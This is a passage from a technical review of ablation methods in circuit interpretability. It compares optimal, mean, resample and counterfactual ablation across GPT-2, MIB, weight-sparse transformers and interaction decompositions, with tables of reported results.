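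$$\alpha_k=\begin{cases}1&\text{with probability }\theta_k-\tfrac12 w_k\\0&\text{with probability }1-\theta_k-\tfrac12 w_k\\\text{uniform between 0 and 1}&\text{with probability }w_k=\theta_k(1-\theta_k).\end{cases}$$

An edge with $\theta_k=0.5$ is fully on in 37.5% of runs, fully ablated in 37.5%, and blended in 25%. At $\theta_k=0.9$, the edge is blended in only 9% of runs.

The algorithm learns from the blended runs. With everything else held fixed,

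$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\alpha_k}\,d\alpha_k=\mathcal{L}(\alpha_k=1)-\mathcal{L}(\alpha_k=0),$$

so the slope of the loss at a uniformly random $\alpha_k$ equals, on average, the difference in loss between keeping the edge and ablating it. The estimate is exact if only one edge is blended. The algorithm blends many at once to get all the estimates from the same runs, on the assumption that the blended edges interfere little with one another. The other edges are mostly on or off, so the estimate describes what an edge contributes when much of the network is already ablated.

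These slopes raise or lower each $\theta_k$, while a penalty on circuit size pushes it down. The same steps also update the constants, but only through fully ablated edges, because a value that works well when blended with the original activation may be a bad replacement for it. By the end, nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the researchers keep every edge with $\theta_k>0.5$. The search takes one to two hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, about as long as the greedy algorithm.

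To score a finished circuit, Li and Janson reset the constants to the means and retrain them with the circuit fixed, so that circuits from every search algorithm get the same treatment. The product example suggests another reason to retrain. The search uses the same constant for many different circuits, and the best value when two components are both ablated can be harmful when only one is.

### Results on GPT-2

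To compare ablation rules on single components, Li and Janson (2024) ablated each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small in turn on the IOI task. They measured the loss gap as a KL divergence. One of the rules, counterfactual mean ablation, replaces a component's output with its average over rewritten prompts, as Wang and colleagues did.

| Rule | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this rule's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
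|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If all of the excess over the optimal gap is spoofing, spoofing makes up 67% of the median component's gap under mean ablation, 82% under resample ablation and 89% under zero ablation. These shares come from ablating components one at a time, so a misleading replacement value can account for most of the measured gap even without joint effects.

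Counterfactual ablation is the reference because its donor prompt shares nearly all its tokens with the original, which limits contradictions between inserted and intact activations. Of the other rules, optimal ablation gives the most similar ranking of components. The two rules also produce gaps of similar size for the median component, but their average gaps differ by a factor of more than eight, so a few components must have much larger gaps under counterfactual ablation.

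In the circuit tests, a circuit of 1,000 edges leaves about 97% of the edges to replace. Li and Janson used uniform gradient sampling to find the best IOI circuit of that size under each rule. The gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits. Using the same search algorithm for all four rules matters because a better algorithm can lower the gap by itself. With counterfactual ablation, uniform gradient sampling found a 385-edge circuit with a gap of 0.220, while the greedy search needed about twice as many edges to do comparably well.

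Each ablation method has its own best circuit, so these percentages don't measure the share of spoofing in any one circuit. If the searches found the best circuits, replacing the means with fitted constants would lower the gap by at least 62% for the circuit chosen with optimal ablation, and by at most 62% for the circuit chosen with mean ablation.

Resampling did particularly badly on IOI because the donor often comes from another template, so its activations don't match the surrounding text at almost every position. The resampling gap was much lower on Greater-Than, where all the prompts come from one template. Using the same constant at every position avoids this problem and makes ablation possible for tasks without well-matched donors. For example, to study the effect of "not" in "Paris is not a city in the country of", an experimenter would have to compare it with a sentence one token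 shorter, which shifts everything after the missing word.

Li and Janson also tested circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower than the manual one, and the best Greater-Than circuit had a gap 42% lower. Under the other rules, optimised circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones had gaps 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits should score well on a good measure, because they rest on a detailed study of the mechanisms, and that spoofing had made them look worse than they are. This is plausible, but it assumes that the manual circuits are nearly complete. The fitted constants could also produce these numbers by making up for what a circuit lacks.

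The paper also uses optimal ablation to remove many attention layers at once from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. At the last token position, it replaces the output of every attention layer after a chosen point with jointly trained constants and leaves the MLP blocks intact. When that point is about layer 35 or later, predictive loss rises by less than 0.01, so the model predicts almost as well without the last dozen or so attention layers at that position.

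### Constants fitted one at a time in the MIB benchmark

The results on other models come from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits on several tasks and models. The researchers use a simpler version of optimal ablation because, they say, their computing resources were limited. For each head or MLP block, they set a constant to the mean activation over the task's data and then train it for up to 1,000 steps. They do this before the search and use the stored constants during it.

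These constants are therefore optimised separately. In the product example, this procedure would end with both constants at 0. Mueller and colleagues also use a different loss, the cross-entropy on the task's data, which rewards predicting the right text instead of matching the intact model. Li and Janson chose the intact model's predictions as the target partly because a subnetwork can beat the full model on one task by leaving out parts that matter for other tasks.

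The search method, edge attribution patching, estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the difference between the original and replacement activations by the gradient of the score with respect to the receiving component's input. This treats each edge as if it were the only one ablated. The constants therefore suit this estimate, but the search doesn't test whether they work in combination.

The benchmark scores all the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation. It measures how much of the full model's logit difference each circuit recovers when between 0.1% and 100% of the edges are kept. The score is the average distance from full recovery, so 0 is best. A second test uses a small model trained to carry out IOI with a known circuit, and measures how well each method ranks the true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

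| Test | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal, fitted separately | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Known circuit (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues report that counterfactual ablation finds the best circuits and that the other two rules score about the same. They expected this, because the counterfactual search most closely resembles the evaluation conditions. Counterfactual ablation has no such advantage on the known circuit, where it came last of the three, though the differences were small. On a held-out test set, the separately fitted constants also did slightly better than counterfactual ablation on multiple choice, scoring 0.11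 against 0.12 (lower is better).

A second score is higher for circuits that do well on the task, whether or not they match the full model. On the IOI task, the optimal constants scored 0.95 with GPT-2 Small, against 0.29 for the means, but with Qwen-2.5 the two were nearly level (0.70 and 0.71). Counterfactual ablation scored 1.20 with GPT-2 Small and 0.26 with Qwen-2.5. The ranking of the ablation rules thus varies a good deal with the model and the score.

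The benchmark doesn't test the claim that jointly fitted constants give the lowest loss gap, because it neither fits the constants jointly nor scores circuits with them. It also has no results for optimal ablation on its two larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Larger models have more components to fit, and Mueller and colleagues left out methods that took more than a week to run. They ran uniform gradient sampling only with counterfactual ablation, and for the larger models it needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor has.

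### Fitted constants and unused routes

A fitted constant can make an ablated model perform well by a route that the intact model never uses. Suppose a model should output $t$, which is 0 or 1 equally often. Component $C$ writes $t$ to the output. Component $A$ outputs 0 or 0.5 at random, unrelated to $t$. A third component, which the experimenter never ablates, also carries $t$, and a further unit adds

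$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t+A-2)$$

to the output. On natural inputs, $t+A-2$ is never above $-0.5$, so this unit is always silent and $C$ alone supplies the answer.

Mean-ablating $A$ and $C$ together fixes the output at 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. Optimal ablation reduces the error to zero by replacing $C$ with 0 and $A$ with 2, so that the silent unit outputs $t$. But if the experimenter ablates $C$ alone, the best constant is 0.5 and the error is 0.25. Adding the irrelevant component $A$ to the ablated set therefore makes $C$ look unnecessary.

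Mean ablation made the model output 0.5 here, which is the best guess without knowing $t$, so it didn't mislead the model. Yet the argument about excess loss would count the whole error of 0.25 as spoofing. The excess is all spoofing only if the model still works in its usual way under the optimal constants. Otherwise, some of it is the loss of what the components normally contribute. Each additional ablated component adds another constant to tune, so a large knockout offers more ways to change how the model works than a small one does.

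Li and Janson doubt that a model keeps spare mechanisms. They also reply that optimal ablation only reduces the computation available to the model, since it adds constants and no new transformations of the data. This is also true in the example above, because the silent unit was already part of the model and a constant was enough to switch it on.

They also tested whether fitting the constants could produce the behaviour from unrelated parts of the model. If it could, random circuits should do well too, so they compared optimised circuits with random circuits of 400 to 500 edges for IOI and 200 to 300 edges for Greater-Than. To save time, they trained the constants for only 200 batches. The table gives the loss gaps.

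| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, random | 4.529 | 6.527 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
| IOI, optimised | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Greater-Than, random | 1.010 | 2.109 | 1.785 | 0.900 |
| Greater-Than, optimised | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

The fitted constants improve random circuits but leave them far worse than the optimised ones. Under optimal ablation, the optimised circuits beat the random ones by about 101 standard deviations of the random results on IOI and 81 on Greater-Than, a larger gap than under any other rule. The short training probably doesn't explain this gap, since further training in a smaller check lowered the loss of random circuits only a little.

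This is good evidence that 19,000 free parameters can't fit the task on their own. It is much weaker evidence about unused routes, because a few hundred random edges out of 32,491 are unlikely to contain any working route from the names to the answer, and no one searched for a random circuit that did. Uniform gradient sampling looks for edges and constants that work well together, which is how one would find an unused route if the model had one.

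If fitted constants helped weak circuits more than strong ones, they would shrink the difference between a manual and an optimised circuit, whatever the quality of either. The table gives mixed evidence for this. Compared with counterfactual ablation, optimal ablation lowered the IOI gap more for random circuits (36%) than for optimised ones (8%). Compared with resample ablation, it lowered the gap more for optimised circuits (90%) than for random ones (58%).

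Comparing fitted constants with the components' natural ranges is easy and would expose the problem in the example with the silent unit, where the constant 2 is four times the largest value that $A$ ever takes. But it would miss unnatural combinations of ordinary values. Starting gradient descent from the means also gives some protection. At the mean of $A$, the silent unit stays at zero under any small change, so gradient descent would not move the constant towards 2. This depends on the activation function being completely flat there, as ReLU is, and GPT-2's MLP blocks use a smoother function.

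For a large joint knockout, a high $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is thus more informative than a low one. If the constants were fitted successfully, a high gap means that the remaining components can't do the task with any fixed values for the ablated ones. A low gap means that they can do it with suitable constants, but doesn't show whether they do so in the intact model.

### Remaining spoofing and the meaning of importance

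Some components have no neutral value. Li and Janson describe a component that normally conveys strong and exact information, so that any constant makes the model favour certain inputs. In the two-input classifier from earlier, the intact model gives its preferred label 99%. Suppose that whatever constant the experimenter inserts, later layers still give one label or the other 99%. The answer is then right on one input and wrong on the other, for an average loss of about 2.25, compared with about 0.64 if the model could split its probability evenly between the labels. Here $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is more than three times the loss due to deletion, and fitting the constant better can't reduce it. Training with dropout would teach the model to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing, but the result would be a different model.

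In a joint ablation, optimal ablation can fit constants that are consistent with one another, but not with every input. The intact components still carry "Mary" on one prompt and "Susan" on the next, while the constants stay the same, so at best the constants avoid favouring any name.

Li and Janson also concede that they have no precise definition of a component's importance. Any measure has to combine many causal effects into one number, and there may be no mathematical proof that one way of combining them is right. Much of their case therefore rests on usefulness. For example, they hide the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" from GPT-2 XL, restore the original output of a few layers, and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" comes back. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% when they hid the subject with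 a fitted constant, and 20.2% when they used random noise. For layers that seem unimportant, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The larger contrast makes it easier to pick out where the model seems to retrieve the fact, but doesn't guarantee that the result is more accurate.

Other definitions of importance would give different numbers even with the same constants. Shapley values, which can be used with any ablation rule, average the effect of removing a component over all the sets of other components that might already be missing. In the product example, $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is 1 when either copy is ablated alone, so an experimenter who ablates the copies one at a time would report that both are essential. If the second copy is already gone, ablating the first as well lowers the gap from 1 to 0. The Shapley value averages $+1$ and $-1$ to zero, which is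 consistent with the model's constant output needing no information from either copy.

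## How far do circuit scores depend on the way the rest of the network is ablated?

A test of a circuit's faithfulness replaces more components at once than any other common experiment. The retained components therefore receive their input from a residual stream that consists mostly of replacement values.

### The original IOI score

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit by replacing 98.9% of all head outputs with averages over ABC prompts. They replaced the outputs of 118 heads at every token position, and the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads at the positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which gives the circuit its well-known faithfulness of 87%.

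They also tested a simpler circuit without the Backup Name Movers or the two Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, or about 97% of it. Leaving out heads that take part in the task had, if anything, improved the score, so faithfulness alone couldn't show which circuit described the model better.

Their second criterion, completeness, therefore asks whether the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ respond alike to further damage. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the incompleteness score for a set $K$ of circuit heads is

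$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big| .$$

Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. If $K$ is that mechanism, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the full model makes the circuit fail while the model still performs the task, which reveals the omission. For the 26-head circuit, the score was small when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search for the worst $K$ found scores up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the simpler circuit did similarly badly under that search.

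Wang and colleagues conclude that their circuit is incomplete. But testing $C\setminus K$ replaces nearly all the model's heads, while testing $M\setminus K$ replaces only a few, so the search may also have found sets $K$ whose removal makes the remaining heads unusually sensitive to the replacement values. The incompleteness score can't distinguish this sensitivity from the effect of heads missing from the circuit.

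### Six choices

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes in such a test. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two matched on all six.

| Choice | Main options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean or resampled | Mean |
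| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore a corrupted one | Damage |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

The last two choices affect what a high score means. If a researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's activations from a run on the normal prompt, components outside the circuit can receive the restored values and pass them on to the output. Ablating everything outside the circuit during a normal run blocks these routes, at least when the researcher ablates edges. The two tests can therefore give the same circuit different scores.

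Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation method on three published circuits. The docstring circuit is from a small four-layer model without MLP blocks, and the task is to predict the next argument in a Python function's documentation. The sports circuit is from Pythia-2.8B, and the task is to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball.

| Change in method | IOI | Docstring | Sports |
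|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Higher | Lower with resampling | Edges only |
| Keep circuit parts only at their specified positions | Higher | Lower | Specified positions only |
| Insert means instead of resampled values | Higher, but not significantly for edges | Much higher for edges | Much higher |

In a node test, a retained head receives the true output of every earlier retained head, even along connections that the circuit doesn't list. An edge test replaces those unlisted connections too. The extra replacement lowered the docstring circuit's score, as expected, but raised the median IOI score to well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

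A circuit can score above 100% whenever the ablation removes something that opposes the right answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of small circuits of neurons, attributes scores above 1 to neurons outside the circuit that suppress the answer on balance. In the IOI circuit, the opposition may come from heads inside the circuit, the Negative Name Movers. These are in layers 10 and 11, and two of the three Name Movers are in layer 9, so in a node test the Negative Name Movers can read the name that those two heads have written. If an edge test cuts that connection, the Negative Name Movers may suppress the name less. This is a conjecture, because Miller and colleagues didn't trace the cause.

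**Token positions.** The IOI score fell when Miller and colleagues kept the circuit's heads at every position instead of only where Wang and colleagues had specified them. At the extra positions, these heads compute from replaced inputs, and the results may reach the heads that do the task. Keeping more of the model intact can therefore lower the score if the added parts lack meaningful inputs. The docstring circuit's score fell when Miller and colleagues restricted its heads to the specified positions. They infer that these heads do necessary work at positions the circuit's discoverers had left out.

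**Means and resampled values.** Resampling inserts the activations of one ABC prompt, which contains three specific names. An inserted "Alice" shouldn't directly affect the IOI score much, because the score compares only the logits of "Mary" and "John". Resampling more likely lowers the score by making the retained heads attend to the wrong place or by changing the norm of the residual stream. If mean ablation reduces that norm by 10%, the final normalisation enlarges every surviving logit difference by about 11%. Some of mean ablation's advantage may therefore be a change of scale, which nobody seems to have measured for this circuit.

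The number of prompts behind the mean also matters. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score kept rising as they added prompts. If the reference prompts vary as much as the test prompts, a mean over $n$ of them moves the ablated heads' total by an average squared distance of

$$V\Big(1+\frac1n\Big),$$

where $V$ is the natural variation of that total. One prompt gives $2V$, the same as resampling from a single donor, seven give $1.14V$, and a very large sample gives $V$. A mean over a few prompts is still partly a resample, and its inserted values favour the names that happened to be in the sample.

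The score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 6 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 on both. Their method gives $3/3.5$, or 86%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 300% and 50%, which average to 175%. On the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher scores.

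A good average can also hide a poor match on every prompt, as the example shows. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can easily become that extreme when the full model's own logit difference is close to zero, but the wide middle range is harder to dismiss. Scores were also systematically higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

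### Weight-sparse transformers

All of these circuits predate 2025 and come from dense models, in which nearly every component reads from the whole residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code, with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The team tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

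For each task, a search learns which nodes to keep, aiming for the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15. It freezes every other node at its mean over the training data, at all token positions. Each node is very small, such as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models of comparable quality. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

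This test is stricter than Wang and colleagues' in one respect, because its reference set is a large body of Python code. Averages over that code contain little information about any particular task, so the circuit has to supply more of the answer than it would with averages over matched prompts.

The sparse weights also limit the number of connections between the circuit and the ablated components. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. That leaves at most 32 that can carry a replacement value into these components or carry their output elsewhere. A neuron in a dense model usually has thousands of connections.

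After the search, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the final logits because the pruned models are often badly calibrated, though they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. The correction can be large. In a choice between two tokens, a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a logit difference of 1.82. If ablation leaves a difference of only 0.5 on every prompt, the loss is 0.47, and multiplying the logits by 3.64 lowers it to 0.15. Rescaling therefore hides a uniform weakening of the logit difference. This is reasonable if the weakening comes from the altered scale of the residual stream, but less so if the circuit lacks components that normally strengthen the answer.

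### Does mean ablation flatter a sparse circuit?

Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is weaker than causal scrubbing, which requires that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on the training data. In their early experiments, even that requirement alone was much harder to meet. They still think mean ablation rarely makes a circuit look better than it is. They argue that unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that these values should then hurt the circuit's performance much more often than help it.

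This argument is sensible for a circuit chosen in advance, but here the search selects the circuit by its performance with these same replacement values. It therefore favours sets of nodes that happen to benefit from them, even if there are only a few. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post that tests the method on language tasks, raises the same concern. According to an outline from the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), pruning reached a low loss even on a nonsense task. If so, a low loss after pruning doesn't by itself show that the intact model has a mechanism for the task.

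The post also compares replacement rules directly. At the same loss, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, although zero is normally the harsher choice. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues force three quarters of the activations at each node location in these models to zero. If a node is 0 on three inputs out of four and 4 on the fourth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Mean ablation would then add a small unnatural constant at thousands of nodes, and the circuit would need extra parts to compensate, making it look worse than it is. But zero ablation could also help by removing interference that the intact model has to handle. Circuit size therefore depends on the replacement rule, but this comparison doesn't establish which size is right.

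The choice of ablation method can also change a comparison between models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained vision transformer and measured how much larger its circuits became, as a share of all nodes. With one pruning method, mean ablation gave increases of 0.70 percentage points at 70% sparsity and 1.46 at 90%. Resampling from images of another class gave 1.09 and 0.18, the second of which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the 90%-sparse model seems to need a larger circuit only under mean ablation. Pruned models also lost more accuracy under mean ablation of random nodes, so the larger circuit may reflect greater sensitivity to the replacement values.

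### Ablating the circuit itself

To guard against inflated scores, Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit's few nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed. This test replaces far fewer values, so it avoids most of the problems caused by ablating everything outside the circuit. It shows that the model needs these nodes for the task, but the model might need them just as much for everything else it does.

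In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested that possibility on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's parts with two methods that estimate the effect of patching, EAP-IG and RelP, and listed the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these lists. They built one version from heads and MLP blocks, and another from individual MLP neurons.

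A circuit is called consistent here if the same components recur from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, the shared circuit included a median of 88.6% of the components listed for a single prompt when those components were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons.

They then zero-ablated each circuit and measured its necessity and specificity gap. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost compared with ablating a random set of the same size, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the other tasks' circuits. They repeated both measurements with mean ablation, using position-by-position averages over corrupted prompts from the task under test.

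| Circuit and ranking method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

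Under both zero and mean ablation, circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but inconsistent. Accuracy losses under the two rules correlate at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. The specificity gaps for neurons are somewhat larger under mean ablation. This may be because zero ablation adds similar damage on every task, or because the averages preserve some of the target task's format, which makes ablating other tasks' circuits less harmful.

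The agreement is less reassuring for the larger parts. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 MLP blocks, the addition circuit found with EAP-IG consists of about 24 MLP blocks and no heads. Replacing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks probably ruins its performance on any task under either rule. The control can't be a fair match either, because although Li and Subramani say it contains the same mix of parts as the circuit, there are only about two MLP blocks outside the circuit to draw from. The necessity of 0.56 may therefore largely reflect the difference between losing MLP blocks and losing heads.

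The neuron results are more convincing because comparing tasks controls for general damage. If the inserted values merely disrupted the model, ablating another task's circuit of similar size should do about as much harm as ablating the task's own. IOI is an exception, since ablating its shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani likewise found that ablating the sparse autoencoder features that recur across IOI prompts had no effect on accuracy in Gemma 2 2B, but ablating each prompt's own top features cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

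Gao and colleagues' circuits consist of parts as small as neurons, so they don't necessarily share the poor specificity of whole MLP blocks. But a collapse in performance on the circuit's own task doesn't show specificity unless performance on unrelated tasks holds up under the same ablation.

### Two opposite errors

The values used outside a circuit can make its faithfulness score too high or too low. A good circuit can score badly because the rest of the network now supplies false information, and the sports circuit is the clearest case. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with means, the model picked the right sport about a third of the time, which is chance. When they resampled the activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the model was never right, because every inserted activation favoured the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0%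 under resampling but did much better under mean ablation. It may have retrieved the right sport both times but been outweighed by the rest of the network under resampling. Miller and colleagues don't treat the 0% as a flaw in the original work, which only aimed to locate where the model recalls an athlete's sport.

A poor circuit can also score well because the replacement values supply information it lacks. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model sees a variable that starts as either a set or a string, and later has to continue its name with ".add" or "+=". Prompts come in pairs that differ in the variable's type but share its name. If an experimenter replaces every activation outside the circuit with its value from the partner prompt, the replacements contain the right name, so the circuit can succeed without the components that copy the name to the end of the prompt. Under mean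 ablation, it has to include those components. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with values from the partner prompt, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

A common formula corrects for some of this help. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) mean-ablates everything outside the circuit and defines faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

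where $m$ is the performance measure and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model is always right about the sport, the circuit is right 60% of the time, and the fully ablated model is right 33% of the time. The circuit's faithfulness is then 40%, since a third of the answers would have been right without it.

The formula does not account for help that the replacement values provide only in combination with the circuit. In the variable task, the fully ablated model runs entirely on the partner's values and gives the partner's answer, which is wrong. The replacement values therefore appear to contribute nothing, although the circuit depends on the name they supply. The correction also depends on the replacement rule, because $m(\varnothing)$ depends on it. Optimal ablation reduces the first error, but its fitted constants can make the second worse.

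### The ablation as part of the question

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines the task, so the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation. They don't conclude that faithfulness scores are worthless.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiled program, so its mechanism is known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the characters. These are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes them and the connection has to be included in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and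 marked down three search algorithms for missing such connections, although all three used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation and had all three algorithms search over edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

Both circuits are correct, but one covers how the model computes the proportion from scratch, and the other covers how it does so when the positions are already given. Similarly, a circuit found on IOI with zero ablation must include the components that make the model output a name, while one found with a mean over IOI-like prompts can omit them because the mean preserves that behavior. A score reported without its replacement rule can therefore be correct but is incomplete, because it doesn't specify which computation the circuit covers.

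This reply applies only to differences that correspond to different questions. Averaging over seven prompts instead of a hundred isn't meant to ask about a different task, and neither is changing the order of averaging or the length of the stream. These differences introduce measurement error, which a researcher can reduce or at least estimate.

The claim being made about a circuit also determines some of the ablation choices. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit defined by edges and token positions needs a test that ablates edges and distinguishes between positions. For the IOI circuit, that test gives a median well over 100%. The 87% figure is also correct, but it measures how much of the average logit difference remains when means over about seven ABC prompts per template replace the outputs of all heads outside the circuit, while all MLP blocks and all connections among the retained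 heads stay in place.

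## How can a real interaction be told from an artefact?

Ablating several components together often does a different amount of damage from the sum of ablating each one alone. This may be because the components work together, or because one backs up the other. Or the replacement values may have disturbed the rest of the network, in which case the difference is weak evidence of how the components normally interact.

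The sign of the difference doesn't settle the matter, because real interactions and disturbances can each produce both signs.

| Joint effect minus sum of single effects | If the interaction is real | If it comes from disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Either component can do the job alone | Two small disturbances cross a threshold together |
| Negative | One component feeds the other, so losing both is no worse than losing one | Each replacement contradicts the other component, and replacing both removes the contradiction |

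### One term for every subset

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact way to split a joint effect. Let $Y(R)$ be the model's score, such as the logit difference, when an experimenter replaces the components in $R$ with their values from a corrupted prompt. The damage is $E(R)=Y(\varnothing)-Y(R)$. For an ablated set $C$,

$$E(C)=\sum_{A\in C}E(A)+\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq C\\|T|\ge2}}X(T),\qquad X(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}E(R).$$

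Each $X(T)$ is the cross-interaction of one subset. For a pair it is $E(AB)-E(A)-E(B)$. For a triplet it is

$$E(ABC)-E(AB)-E(AC)-E(BC)+E(A)+E(B)+E(C),$$

which is the part of the joint damage that neither the single effects nor the pairs account for.

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296. If larger subsets are included, the circuit has about 67 million cross-interaction terms and the full set of heads has about $2\times10^{43}$. No one can measure them all, but one joint ablation and one ablation of each component are enough to find their total.

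Interactions can be large even when their total is small, because positive and negative terms cancel. The single effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues list for the 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66, and ablating all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, so the cross-interactions total only $-0.91$. Yet two groups of pair terms, 44 of the 325 in all, have much larger sums of opposite sign. Both groups involve the four S-Inhibition heads, which keep the Name Movers from attending to the repeated name. The 36 terms pairing the S-Inhibition heads with the nine earlier heads that help detect the repetition sum to $-3.49$, and the eight pairing them with the two Negative Name Movers sum to $+2.62$.

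The decomposition holds exactly for any network and any replacement values, even when the ablation badly disturbs the network, because it defines each cross-interaction as whatever the smaller subsets leave unexplained. A large $X(T)$ therefore shows that the effects didn't add up, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a real interaction or an artefact of the disturbance.

### Displacement and curvature

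Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what limits the interaction between a single component and the rest of the residual stream. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's outputs on the normal and the corrupted prompt, and $\delta_B$ the same difference for everything else in the stream at that point. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the stream there into the final score, and $z'$ the stream on the corrupted prompt. The interaction compares four runs:

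$$I=\Psi(z'+\delta_M+\delta_B)-\Psi(z'+\delta_M)-\Psi(z'+\delta_B)+\Psi(z').$$

The first and third terms give the effect of the component when the rest of the stream is normal, and the second and fourth give its effect when the rest is corrupted. $I$ is the difference between these two effects. Integrating along both displacements gives

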